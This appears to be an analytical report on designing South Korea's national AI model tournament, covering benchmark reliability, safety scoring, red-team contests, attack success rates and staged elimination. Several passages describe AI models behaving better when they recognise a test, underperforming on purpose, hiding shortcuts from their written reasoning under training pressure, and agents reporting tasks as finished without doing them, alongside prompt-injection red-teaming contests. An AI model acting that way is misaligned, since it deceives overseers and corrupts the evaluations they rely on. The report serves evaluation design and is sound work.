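Reliability also includes admitting ignorance. AA-Omniscience, one of the tests in the AAII, measures this with a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share where it guessed instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the world on the AAII in November, with a hallucination rate of 59%. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon was nine points ahead of Argon on the overall index.

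LG's model showed a similar split. According to Han and Kim, it ranked ninth in the world for suppressing hallucinations but last of the four Korean models on the AAII. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in version 5.0.1 of the index, but the other eight tests can easily outweigh it.

The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own, though. Suppose two models each face 100 questions.

| | Model C | Model D |
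|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 21 |
| Declined | 20 | 49 |
| Hallucination rate | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 21 ÷ 70 = 30% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% | 21 ÷ 51 ≈ 41% |

Model D has the better hallucination rate, but a larger share of the answers it gives are false. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate and be useless. A ministry should look at the counts of correct, false and declined answers, and could weight each one. In a benefits office, for example, a false answer may do much more damage than "I don't know".

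### Gaming a safety score

The simplest way to raise a safety score is to treat everything as dangerous. R-Judge, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are right. R-Judge's main score, called F1, combines these two figures:

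*F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69*

This beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. Scoring safe and unsafe records separately and averaging the two results fixes the problem, because the program then gets 50%, no better than guessing. A safety test for a public chatbot needs the same balance, so it should include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to throw away old medicines, and deduct marks from models that refuse to answer them.

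A developer can also train on the test's prompts, and this may be easier for safety than for maths because the right response is often a refusal. Companies that test themselves can choose which results to publish. LG AI Research announced an average of 94.6 for K-EXAONE 2.0 on two safety tests, one of which covers both Korean and international standards. It compared this with 89.0 for the Chinese model Qwen3.5 and 65.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Max, but gave no scores for the other Korean teams. LG has released the model publicly, so an examiner could write new prompts of the same kind and check whether the score holds.

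#### Recognising a test

New prompts help less if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Needham and colleagues studied this in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 records of tests and real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues updated the work in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), with 746 records and 12 newer models. They showed each model a record and asked several questions about whether it came from a test.

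Given one test record and one real record picked at random, a model that can't tell them apart has a 50% chance of rating the test record as more test-like. For the 12 models, that chance ranged from 76% to 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

Models may distinguish test prompts from real ones even when nobody asks them to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt using the models' internal activity. But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. The best evidence that recognition can affect behaviour comes from experiments that Li and colleagues cite, in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed.

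A model that recognises when it is being tested could outscore a safer one. Suppose Model E behaves badly in 10% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of test conversations. It will then behave badly in only 2% of test conversations. Model F behaves badly in 5% of conversations, whether or not they are tests. Model E would get the better safety score despite behaving badly twice as often in real use.

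An examiner can make a test harder for a model to recognise by starting from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe an OpenAI method that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has a different model write a new one. A ministry could do this with conversations from public offices, if it removed personal details and the users agreed. It could also use EvalDetectBench to find which of its tests are easiest to spot.

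A model might also do badly on purpose on tests of dangerous knowledge, where a low score looks safe. Developers have begun to check for this. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

#### Penalising what a model writes

Examiners can also look for bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning, as Artificial Analysis does when it checks for overfitting, but this evidence is fragile. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to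 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved much more than it had. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A tournament that deducted marks for suspicious reasoning would encourage developers to apply such penalties. It would be better to score what the model does and use the reasoning only to decide where to look more closely. This would weaken, but not remove, developers' motive to tidy up the reasoning.

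### A weight or a gate

If a ministry has a safety test it trusts, it can include the result as a weighted part of each team's total score. Or it can use the test as a safety gate, a minimum standard that every team must meet whatever its other scores.

| | Ability | Safety | Total, 2% weight on safety | Total, 30% weight on safety | Gate at 60, then ability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 40 | 79.2 | 68.0 | Out |
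| Team B | 65 | 80 | 65.3 | 69.5 | Wins |

If safety counts for 2% of the score, close to its weight in South Korea, Team A wins easily with a much less safe model. At 30%, Team B wins, but three more points of ability would raise Team A's total to 70.1 and put it back in front without making its model any safer. Under the gate, Team A would lose no matter how high its ability score was.

The gate, though, gives Team B no reward for being 20 points above the minimum. Suppose Team B could gain six points of ability by shifting work away from safety, at a loss of 20 safety points. Under the gate alone, this would raise its score, because it would still pass and only ability counts after that. With a 30% weight on safety, the same move would cut its total from 69.5 to 67.7. Using both the gate and the weight would keep Team A out and give Team B a reason to stay well above the minimum. A separate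 gate for each serious danger would also help, so that high marks for refusing to help with weapons can't make up for leaking personal data.

A strict pass mark makes luck matter more for teams close to it. Suppose a model must behave safely on at least 95% of 400 prompts. A model that behaves safely 94% of the time in the long run has nearly a one-in-four chance of passing, and one that behaves safely 96% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of failing. With 1,600 prompts, these chances fall to about 5% and 2%. A longer test costs more, but the expense is easier to justify when a single score can end a team's funding.

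The ministry also has to be willing to enforce a safety gate. South Korea plans to keep two of its three teams in February, but two might fail the gate. If the ministry hasn't said in advance what it would do in that case, it will be under pressure to lower the standard. The ministry could give a failing team a few weeks to repair its model and take a new version of the test, or it could accept a single finalist. It already applies a minimum standard of independence, so a gate wouldn't be new to the teams.

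### The Korean AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a public body that opened in November 2024, could run such a gate. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, says it has carried out safety evaluations for the tournament. But in the interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), Kim stressed that the institute doesn't license models or stop releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide how to act on it. The ministry itself would therefore have to write the gate into the tournament's rules.

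Kim said the institute's biggest remaining problem was access, because companies don't automatically let it test their models. The ministry could solve this for the tournament by making access a condition of entry. The institute has also asked the government for a test site cut off from outside networks, so that an agent that goes wrong during a test can't damage other systems. Kim warned that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English, which is a good reason not to rely on foreign scores.

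Outsiders have seen very little of the institute's findings. In May 2026 it listed 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested over 16 months, with the kinds of test but no detailed results. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that people in the industry suspected one reason for leaving out the results was reluctance to show how foreign models compared with those in the tournament.

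In June the institute published detailed figures from a joint test with Singapore, without naming the models. Some agents that were good at their work still handled private data unsafely, and some reported a job as finished when they hadn't used the tools it required. An examiner who looked only at the agents' final reports could have credited them with work they hadn't done.

Kim told 이 that from now on the institute would publish as much as it could unless the company refused, and that it might withhold some models' names. A company with a bad result has the most reason to refuse, so the published results could make Korean models look safer than they are. The ministry could instead ask its teams to accept NIST's rule, so that none could withdraw quietly after handing over its model.

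The institute is not fully separate from the tournament either, since it belongs to a research body under the science ministry. Kim wants specialist private firms to take on some of the testing, which would spread the work but could create new conflicts of interest. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes one such firm, Selectstar, which tests companies' AI services for weaknesses. Selectstar is also the data supplier in SK Telecom's consortium, so it could not fairly test any of the three remaining teams.

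## What red-team rounds add

Selectstar attacks the services it tests to find their weaknesses. This makes it a red team, a group of people or programs that try to make a model fail or do harm. A ministry could add a round of such attacks to its tournament if it found attackers with fewer ties to the competing teams. South Korea's August evaluation had no separate red-team round.

A developer that trains its model on imitations of a fixed safety test can get a perfect score even if a slightly different request would still succeed. An attacker who gets a refusal can change the request and try again. One reason CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives for holding contests between human attackers is that real adversaries keep looking for new methods and adapt them to each target. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian,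 Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites defences that had reportedly stopped every attack but failed against attackers who adapted.

A red-team round would also change how teams prepare. A team that doesn't know which attacks are coming has to make its model resist as many as possible. (Like other safety tests, the round would need harmless requests too.)

### NIST's cipher contests

The best precedent for a government contest in which outsiders attack the entries comes from cryptography. NIST, which runs the face recognition tests, has chosen encryption methods by publishing the candidates and inviting researchers worldwide to look for flaws.

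NIST used a contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects sensitive but unclassified US government information. In 1998 it accepted 15 candidates and asked cryptographers to analyse them. The researchers discussed their results at a conference in March 1999, and NIST took public comments until 15 April before cutting the field to five. After further public analysis, it chose the cipher Rijndael (NIST 2001).

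NIST later held a contest for methods that would resist quantum computers. The security blog Ride the Lightning counts 69 candidates in 2017, 26 in 2019, and seven finalists with eight alternates in 2020. One finalist was Rainbow, a method for signing digital files. It had survived two cuts when Ward Beullens of IBM published an attack on it in February 2022. SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis* reports that he could break its basic security level in 53 hours. In July, NIST chose the other two signature finalists as standards.

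NIST also kept four alternates under review for possible later use, according to its *Third Round Status Report*. Researchers soon broke one of them, SIKE, with an attack that needed only ordinary computers. That year, researchers also published an attack on SPHINCS+, a signature method that NIST had selected.

The public attacks broke Rainbow about five months before NIST made its choice, and broke SIKE while NIST was still considering it. But both methods had been under expert review for about five years by then, so three weeks of attacks that find nothing are fairly weak evidence that a model is safe.

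### How models differ from ciphers

A forged signature either passes the check or doesn't, so anyone can confirm that an attack like Beullens's works. Some failures of AI models are nearly as easy to confirm. In a Singapore contest in January 2026, each attacker tried to make AI applications reveal a different piece of hidden text. In an earlier contest there, described in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* by IMDA, the government body responsible for digital policy, participants looked for cultural stereotypes in models' answers. But people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is a stereotype, particularly when they come from different countries.

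Ciphers also change less during a contest than AI models do. NIST let teams submit "tweaks" before the fourth round of its post-quantum cryptography contest, but it expected them to be minor and planned to publish the accepted versions (Inside Quantum Technology, *Announcement from NIST PQC Standardization Process, NIST has identified four candidate algorithms*). An AI developer can retrain its model on every attack that succeeded, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the retraining fixed the weakness or only blocked those examples.

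A ministry could withhold some attacks from the developer to check whether a fix works beyond the examples the developer saw. Suppose attackers find 200 ways to make a model leak private data, and the ministry gives the developer 150 of them. If the new version resists nearly all of the 150 but still fails on 20 of the other 50, the developer has mostly patched the examples it was given. This check works only if the 50 differ from the 150 in more than wording.

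A ministry can't disqualify every model that red-teamers break. In two large public contests held in 2025, attackers broke every model, so that rule would have left no winner. The ministry therefore has to decide which failures are unacceptable, or compare how easily each model fails.

### What an attack success rate means

The usual way to compare models is by attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. The result depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

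*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

| Tries | Model A, 1% per try | Model B, 0.5% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 392 | 98% | 86% |

Suppose a single try breaks Model A 1% of the time and Model B 0.5% of the time. If one examiner reports the success rate after one try on Model A and another reports it after ten tries on Model B, the published rates will be 1% and about 5%, and Model B will look worse even though it is harder to break.

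This has happened in published research on attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the second came from a single answer. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with the model set to give highly varied answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 sophisticated methods in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

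Judging errors can also make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two models actually succeed, and an automatic judge is right 80% of the time about both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured attack success rates differ.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
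| Real successes that the judge counts | 380 | 450 |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

A ministry that relied on this judge would see a 14-point gap where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and correcting the rates. They also want examiners to check that the requests are harmful. Of ten requests that one study had treated as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity, they thought only one was a clear breach.

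Their criticism applies to comparisons. They accept that red teaming can prove a particular failure is possible, which may be all a ministry needs to enforce a minimum standard.

### The public contests of 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted two contests in 2025 that tested AI agents. The first ran for a month in March and April, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses its results. Dziemian and colleagues studied the second, held late that year, with help from the British and American governments' institutes. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) covers the January contest in Singapore, which the government ran itself.

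| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 | Singapore, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 | 2 |
| Scenarios or tasks | 44 | 41 | 7, each in English and a regional language |
| Attackers | Nearly 2,000 | 464 | More than 80, by invitation |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | About 272,000 | Not given |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 | Not given |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 | Token prizes |

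Even within one contest, the success rate depends on what people count. In the spring 2025 contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and Gray Swan reported rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models. Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions instead and got an average of 12.7%.

They also tested models with a selection of the attacks that had worked. On a single try, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. Within ten tries, most models failed in nearly all the scenarios. A ministry that recorded only whether a model failed within ten tries would have seen little difference between most of the models.

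#### Whether the rankings were stable

In the late 2025 contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found that the order of the models stayed largely the same as attempts accumulated. They then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Claude Opus 4.5 still came first, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, previously last by a wide margin, did better than two other models, at 45% against 51% and 53%.

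The second test used only attacks that had already beaten at least one model, so the rates rose. But the model in last place also changed with the testing method, which is awkward for a tournament that eliminates the last-placed team. Cisco, which sells security products, also found that a group of models ranked differently under single-message attacks than under attacks spread over a conversation (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*).

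Small gaps between models are less reliable than the number of attempts suggests, because the attempts weren't independent. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. With 12,000 independent attempts on each of two models, the margin of error on the gap between success rates of 0.5% and 1% would be about 0.2 points. If one of those skilled people had preferred a different model, the rates could have moved by more than that.

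There is good evidence that the largest differences between models were real. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models in the contest, while none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

These differences would also give a ministry information that an ability benchmark can't. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between attack success and scores on a science test, and with so few models it could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. By contrast, scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly followed ability.

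Singapore's contest ranked the attackers instead of the models. It included SEA-LION, a model from the state-backed programme AI Singapore, but the report gives no separate results for it. The most useful finding for South Korea is that attack success rates varied by language. One family of attacks succeeded 22% of the time in English and 53% in the regional languages, although another did better in English (38% against 26%). Attackers also found that the same prompt could produce a leak on one try and a refusal on the next, so an examiner would need to repeat each attack before counting it.

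#### Measuring the cost of an attack

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids some of these difficulties. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a dependable way past each model's safeguards. An attack counted as dependable if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology.

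Finding a dependable attack cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. Measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the test doesn't show which of the two strongest models is safer. The costs also assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI thinks an expert could find ten times as many dependable attacks for some models.

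### Running a round in South Korea

The first difficulty is time, because the late 2025 contest took three weeks and the ministry has only about two between the teams' January deadline and its own decision. It would have to delay its decision, accept a shorter round, or begin by attacking unfinished models and then repeat the successful attacks on the final ones.

Money should be less of a problem. The prizes for the spring 2025 contest came to roughly 240 million won, about 0.6% of what it costs to rent one Korean team's chips for six months. Computing and staff would add to the cost of a contest.

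In the public contests, people could choose which model to attack, so some models were attacked more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 drew 12,000. The ministry could instead hire 60 attackers and give each of them 100 attempts on each of the three models, for a total of 18,000. The attackers would get the models in random order, without being told which was which. A very skilled attacker would then affect the results of all three models.

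Suppose the gap between two models' success rates varies from one attacker to another with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The margin of error on the average gap is then:

*1.96 × 4 / √60 ≈ 1.0 percentage point*

The ministry could distinguish a model with a 3% failure rate from one with a 5% rate, but not from one with a 3.5% rate. All the models should also enter on the same day. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, after attackers had practised on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its failure rate.

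The ministry also has to decide whether to test models with their filters on, off or both. The organisers of the late 2025 contest asked companies to switch off any filters around their models, and showed attackers the whole conversation up to the point of attack. This allows a fair comparison of the models themselves, but makes attacks easier than they would usually be in practice. A public office that will use a team's own service needs a test with the filters on. If anyone can download the model, as with LG's, the ministry should also test it without filters.

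The ministry could copy parts of both Gray Swan contests to decide what counts as a failure. In the later one, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the final reply hid this from the user. In the earlier one, attackers could appeal to human experts at the government institutes. The ministry should write the definitions before the round starts, preferably without the teams. Anthropic proposed the late 2025 contest, advised on its design, and had the top-ranked model. The attackers couldn't see the models' names and there is no sign of unfairness, but a losing Korean team would certainly object to a similar arrangement.

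Organisers could then use the results to disqualify models with the worst failures and count lesser failures in the score. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard based on defences that other developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI. A Korean version would need to include attacks in Korean.

#### What attackers have reason to report

Rival teams would be highly motivated attackers, since eliminating a competitor could save their own place. They would also have reasons to hide some of what they found. Suppose LG's staff discover 60 attacks, 30 that work only on SK Telecom's model and 30 that work only on their own. If LG reports only the attacks on SK Telecom's model, that model looks much less safe than LG's, although the two are equally weak. A team might also save an attack for the last days of the round, when its rival has no time to respond.

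The ministry could run every reported attack on all three models and set an early deadline for reports, but neither rule would make LG reveal the other 30 attacks. It would be safer to base the points on independent attackers' results and treat rivals' reports as leads. Staff could then confirm those leads and use them to enforce the gate.

Independent attackers need the right rewards as well. If the ministry pays for each success, an attacker who finds one working method can collect repeatedly by making small changes to it. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but still found 63 nearly identical attacks from one person that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Those successes are evidence of how widely one weakness spreads, but the ministry would learn little from paying for each variation.

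A red team can also have a high success rate while trying only a few types of attack. 정 reports that researchers at KAIST, a Korean technology university, built an automated red team that found 134 distinct types of attack, compared with 17 for earlier methods, while succeeding 92% of the time. The ministry could pay most for the first confirmed example of each new type and much less for repeats. In Singapore, a task was worth fewer points as more people solved it, which gave attackers a reason to try unsolved tasks. But two attackers may disagree about whether their methods are different, so the ministry would need experts to group the attacks and hear appeals before it paid.

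## Does elimination in stages select better models?

A tournament with several rounds lets attackers and other examiners test a developer's models more than once, so they learn more about the developer. But it also eliminates teams along the way, so examiners may never test a team again after one bad result.

Stages let a government commit money as evidence arrives and replace a faulty or leaked test before the next round. A team that gets lucky in one round also has to succeed again in the next. If a weak team has a 50% chance of surviving each round, it will survive three rounds only 12.5% of the time. If the test changes between rounds, a team that has practised for one narrow test also has to start again.

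The same arithmetic works against strong teams. Suppose the best team has a 10% chance of coming last in each round through bad luck, and luck in one round is unrelated to luck in the next. Its chance of surviving three rounds is:

*0.9³ ≈ 0.73*

The government would therefore eliminate its best team 27% of the time. Later rounds can remove a weak team that was kept by mistake, but they cannot bring back the best team once it has been dropped.

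A single large cut can be even riskier. Suppose a government wants to reduce five teams to two. One team is really five points better than the other four, which are equally good, but each score also varies by luck, with a standard deviation of five points. Supporting a team costs 40 billion won per round, for three rounds.

| Method | Chance of keeping the best team | Cost (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
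| Drop three teams after the first test | 73% | 360 |
| Drop the last-placed team after each of three tests | 79% | 480 |
| Test all five teams three times, then drop three on their average scores | 89% | 600 |

Stages are a compromise here. They beat a single early cut, but they lose some accuracy because each round ignores the earlier scores.

### Whether stages draw more effort

Economists have mostly studied how hard contestants work in elimination tournaments, rather than whether elimination selects better ones. An early win is valuable partly because it gives the winner a chance at larger prizes later. Rosen (1986), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, points out that this motive weakens as the final approaches, so the top prize has to be especially large to keep contestants working hard.

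For example, suppose evenly matched contestants get nothing for losing a semi-final, 20 for losing the final and 60 for winning it. Ignoring the cost of effort, winning the semi-final is worth 40, the average of 20 and 60. Winning the final is also worth 40, the difference between 60 and 20. To keep the incentive equal in both rounds, the last increase in the prize (from 20 to 60) has to be twice as large as the one before (from 0 to 20). If South Korea gives its two February finalists equal support and holds no more rounds, the tournament will give them no further reason to improve.

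*Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) analyzes contests in which whoever puts in the most effort always wins. If each unit of effort is as hard as the last, a sponsor that wants the most total effort can do no better than a single contest. A sponsor that wants only the best single entry should split the contestants into two groups and hold a final between the winners, if there are enough contestants. When each unit of effort is harder than the last, splitting the contestants can raise total effort too. A ministry that wants one excellent model resembles the second sponsor, but four or five teams may be too few to split. Moldovanu and Sela also assume that first-stage work has no lasting effect, whereas AI developers carry data, code and experience into the next round.

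In *The optimal multi-stage contest*, Fu and Lu (2009) modeled a format closer to Korea's, in which all remaining contestants compete against each other in every round. They found that if luck matters enough, each extra stage increases total effort, so the sponsor should drop one contestant at a time and give the whole prize to the final winner. Here is their model with four equal teams and a prize of 100 billion won, where each team's chance of coming first equals its share of total spending.

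| Round | Teams | Spending per team (billion won) | Total spending (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-round contest | 4 | 18.8 | 75.0 |
| Staged contest, round 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Staged contest, round 2 | 3 | 6.9 | 20.8 |
| Staged contest, round 3 | 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Total spending rises only from 75 to about 81 billion won, but the eventual winner spends about 35 billion instead of 19 billion. This is a good argument for stages if the government will use only the winning model. But teams spend least in the first round, so the government would eliminate the first teams based on weak evidence of what they can do. This model also assumes identical teams, so it can't show whether stages pick the right one.

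### Gambling near the cut

Teams can also choose how much risk to take. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, added this choice to Lazear and Rosen's model of rank-based contests and found that contestants take too much risk and work too little. Giving the top prize to the most moderate result could fix this in theory, but a ministry looking for an excellent AI model could hardly do so.

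When a contest eliminates the last-placed team, a team's temptation to take risks depends on how close it is to the cut. Suppose a safe plan gives a score with a standard deviation of two points. A risky plan, such as an untried training method, lowers the expected score by one point but raises the standard deviation to eight.

| Expected score under the safe plan | Survival with the safe plan | Survival with the risky plan |
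|---|---|---|
| 4 points above the cut | 98% | 65% |
| 4 points below the cut | 2% | 27% |

The trailing team should gamble, even though this makes its model worse on average. If the gamble succeeds, the team may eliminate a better one that avoided the risk.

Adding contestants can make this worse. In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) studied single-prize contests between strong and weak contestants. A strong contestant beats a weak one if both play safe, while a gamble leads to either the best possible result or the worst. Suppose half of all potential contestants are strong, and a gamble gives a weak contestant a 20% chance of the best result and a strong one 25%.

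If each contestant is equally likely to be strong or weak, a weak one in a contest of two should play safe. It has a 50% chance of facing another weak contestant and would then win half the time, so its chance of winning is 25%. With three contestants, playing safe would win only about 8% of the time if the others also did so, so weak contestants gamble. Adding the third contestant lowers the chance that a strong one wins from 75% to about 67%, though it would have raised it to 87.5% if everyone had kept playing safe. Extra places, like the one South Korea gave Motif, can therefore bring in a strong team and still make the choice less reliable.

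#### Six months to the next test

Hvide and Kristiansen cite hasty work as an example of a risky method. Short deadlines encourage haste and discourage work that takes longer than one round.

Suppose a team can either buy practice data and gain three points within a month, or spend nine months rebuilding its training process so that the model handles personal data more safely, which would gain six points in the following evaluation. If the team has a two-thirds chance of still being in the contest by then, the slow project is worth four points on average. That is more than three, but the points would come too late to save the team in this round, so a team close to elimination will buy the practice data.

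A six-month round favours quick safety work, such as training a model to refuse attacks that testers have already found, over deeper changes that take longer. Longer rounds would help, but the government would pay more for each decision, and the models might be out of date by the time it chose.

### Is a gap of 3.2 points decisive?

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, we need to know how much the scores might have varied with different judges and questions.

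Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to do this for language models. A standard error is the typical amount by which a score differs from its long-run average. If two models answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the gap between them more certain:

*standard error of the gap = √(a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b)*

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' standard errors and *r* is the correlation between their results on individual questions. Suppose two models score 60% and 55% on 500 questions. If their results are uncorrelated, the 95% margin of error on the five-point gap is about 6.1 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 4.3 points, so the lead is probably real.

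Related questions make a benchmark score less precise. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error. The same could happen with AA-Briefcase, because many of its office tasks share a project with other tasks.

Miller's formula also works for judges, because a strict judge tends to mark every team down. Suppose the ten Korean experts' marks had a standard deviation of 3.5, a tenth of the marks available. The standard error of their average would be 3.5 ÷ √10 ≈ 1.1 marks, giving a margin of error of about 2.2 marks. For the total scores, suppose also that users' marks had a standard deviation of a fifth of the marks available, and that the benchmark gap had a standard error of half a point.

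| Part of the score | Standard error of the gap, unrelated marks | Standard error of the gap, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Start-up heads | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Citizens | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Benchmarks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All parts combined | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| 95% margin of error | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The 3.2-point gap is larger than one margin but smaller than the other. The ministry could use the individual marks to work out which margin is closer to the truth, but it has published only averages. If the experts disagreed twice as much as this, their marks alone would make both margins wider than 3.2 points. The calculation also leaves out any advantage from a familiar company name.

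The first and third of the surviving teams are 1.6 points apart, which is well inside both margins. On these assumptions, the ministry can't tell from the August scores which of the three is best, and luck could easily decide a February result that close.

A ministry can check beforehand whether its test is long enough, as Miller recommends. In the 500-question example, even with a correlation of 0.5, the ministry would need about 2,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point difference. Running each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, but repeats cannot make up for too few questions.

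### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, is a close precedent for a staged government contest between AI systems. Entrants built systems that find and repair software security flaws without human help. A semi-final in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, and the finalists had a year to improve their systems before the final. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million.

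Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the organisers' records and the finalists' code. Some of these researchers belonged to the winning team and others worked for the organiser. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs and didn't tell the teams where they were. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a language model couldn't recall them from training data. The systems then ran for about 143 hours, and each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language-model use.

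A system could earn:

- up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, by making the program fail;
- up to 6 points for a repair that left the program working;
- up to 1 point for judging whether another tool's warning was genuine;
- up to 7 points for linking these findings correctly in one report, with a penalty of up to 7 for linking them wrongly.

Slow answers earned as little as half the points, and inaccurate systems lost part of their score. The accuracy penalty moved Trail of Bits into second place. Theori had more points before the penalty but finished 8.7 points behind.

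DARPA reports that the teams together found 37% of the planted flaws in the semi-final and 86% in the final, and that the share they repaired rose from 25% to 68%. The figures for the final match Zhang and colleagues' count of 63 planted flaws, of which the teams found 54 and repaired 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which lowers the shares to 77% and 61%. The contest doesn't account for all of the improvement, because language models also got better during that year and the tasks changed.

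#### What the ranking measured

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to breakdowns, and conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have come in the top three. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped the second- and third-place systems. Another system finished with 9.6 points after its main scheduler ran out of memory.

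The ranking was therefore good evidence of which systems could run unattended for six days, but much weaker evidence of which team had the best methods. That might be enough for a ministry that wants a working product, but it might not be for one choosing a developer to fund for years.

The semi-final's scoring rules also disadvantaged teams that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them, because a system could earn points for a repair only if it had first proved that the flaw existed. DARPA corrected this for the final, but too late for any team the rule had already eliminated.

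#### What carried over to real software

The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the teams repaired 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, of which 12 were repaired. This is strong evidence that the skill carried over, since nobody could have practised for flaws that even the organisers didn't know about.

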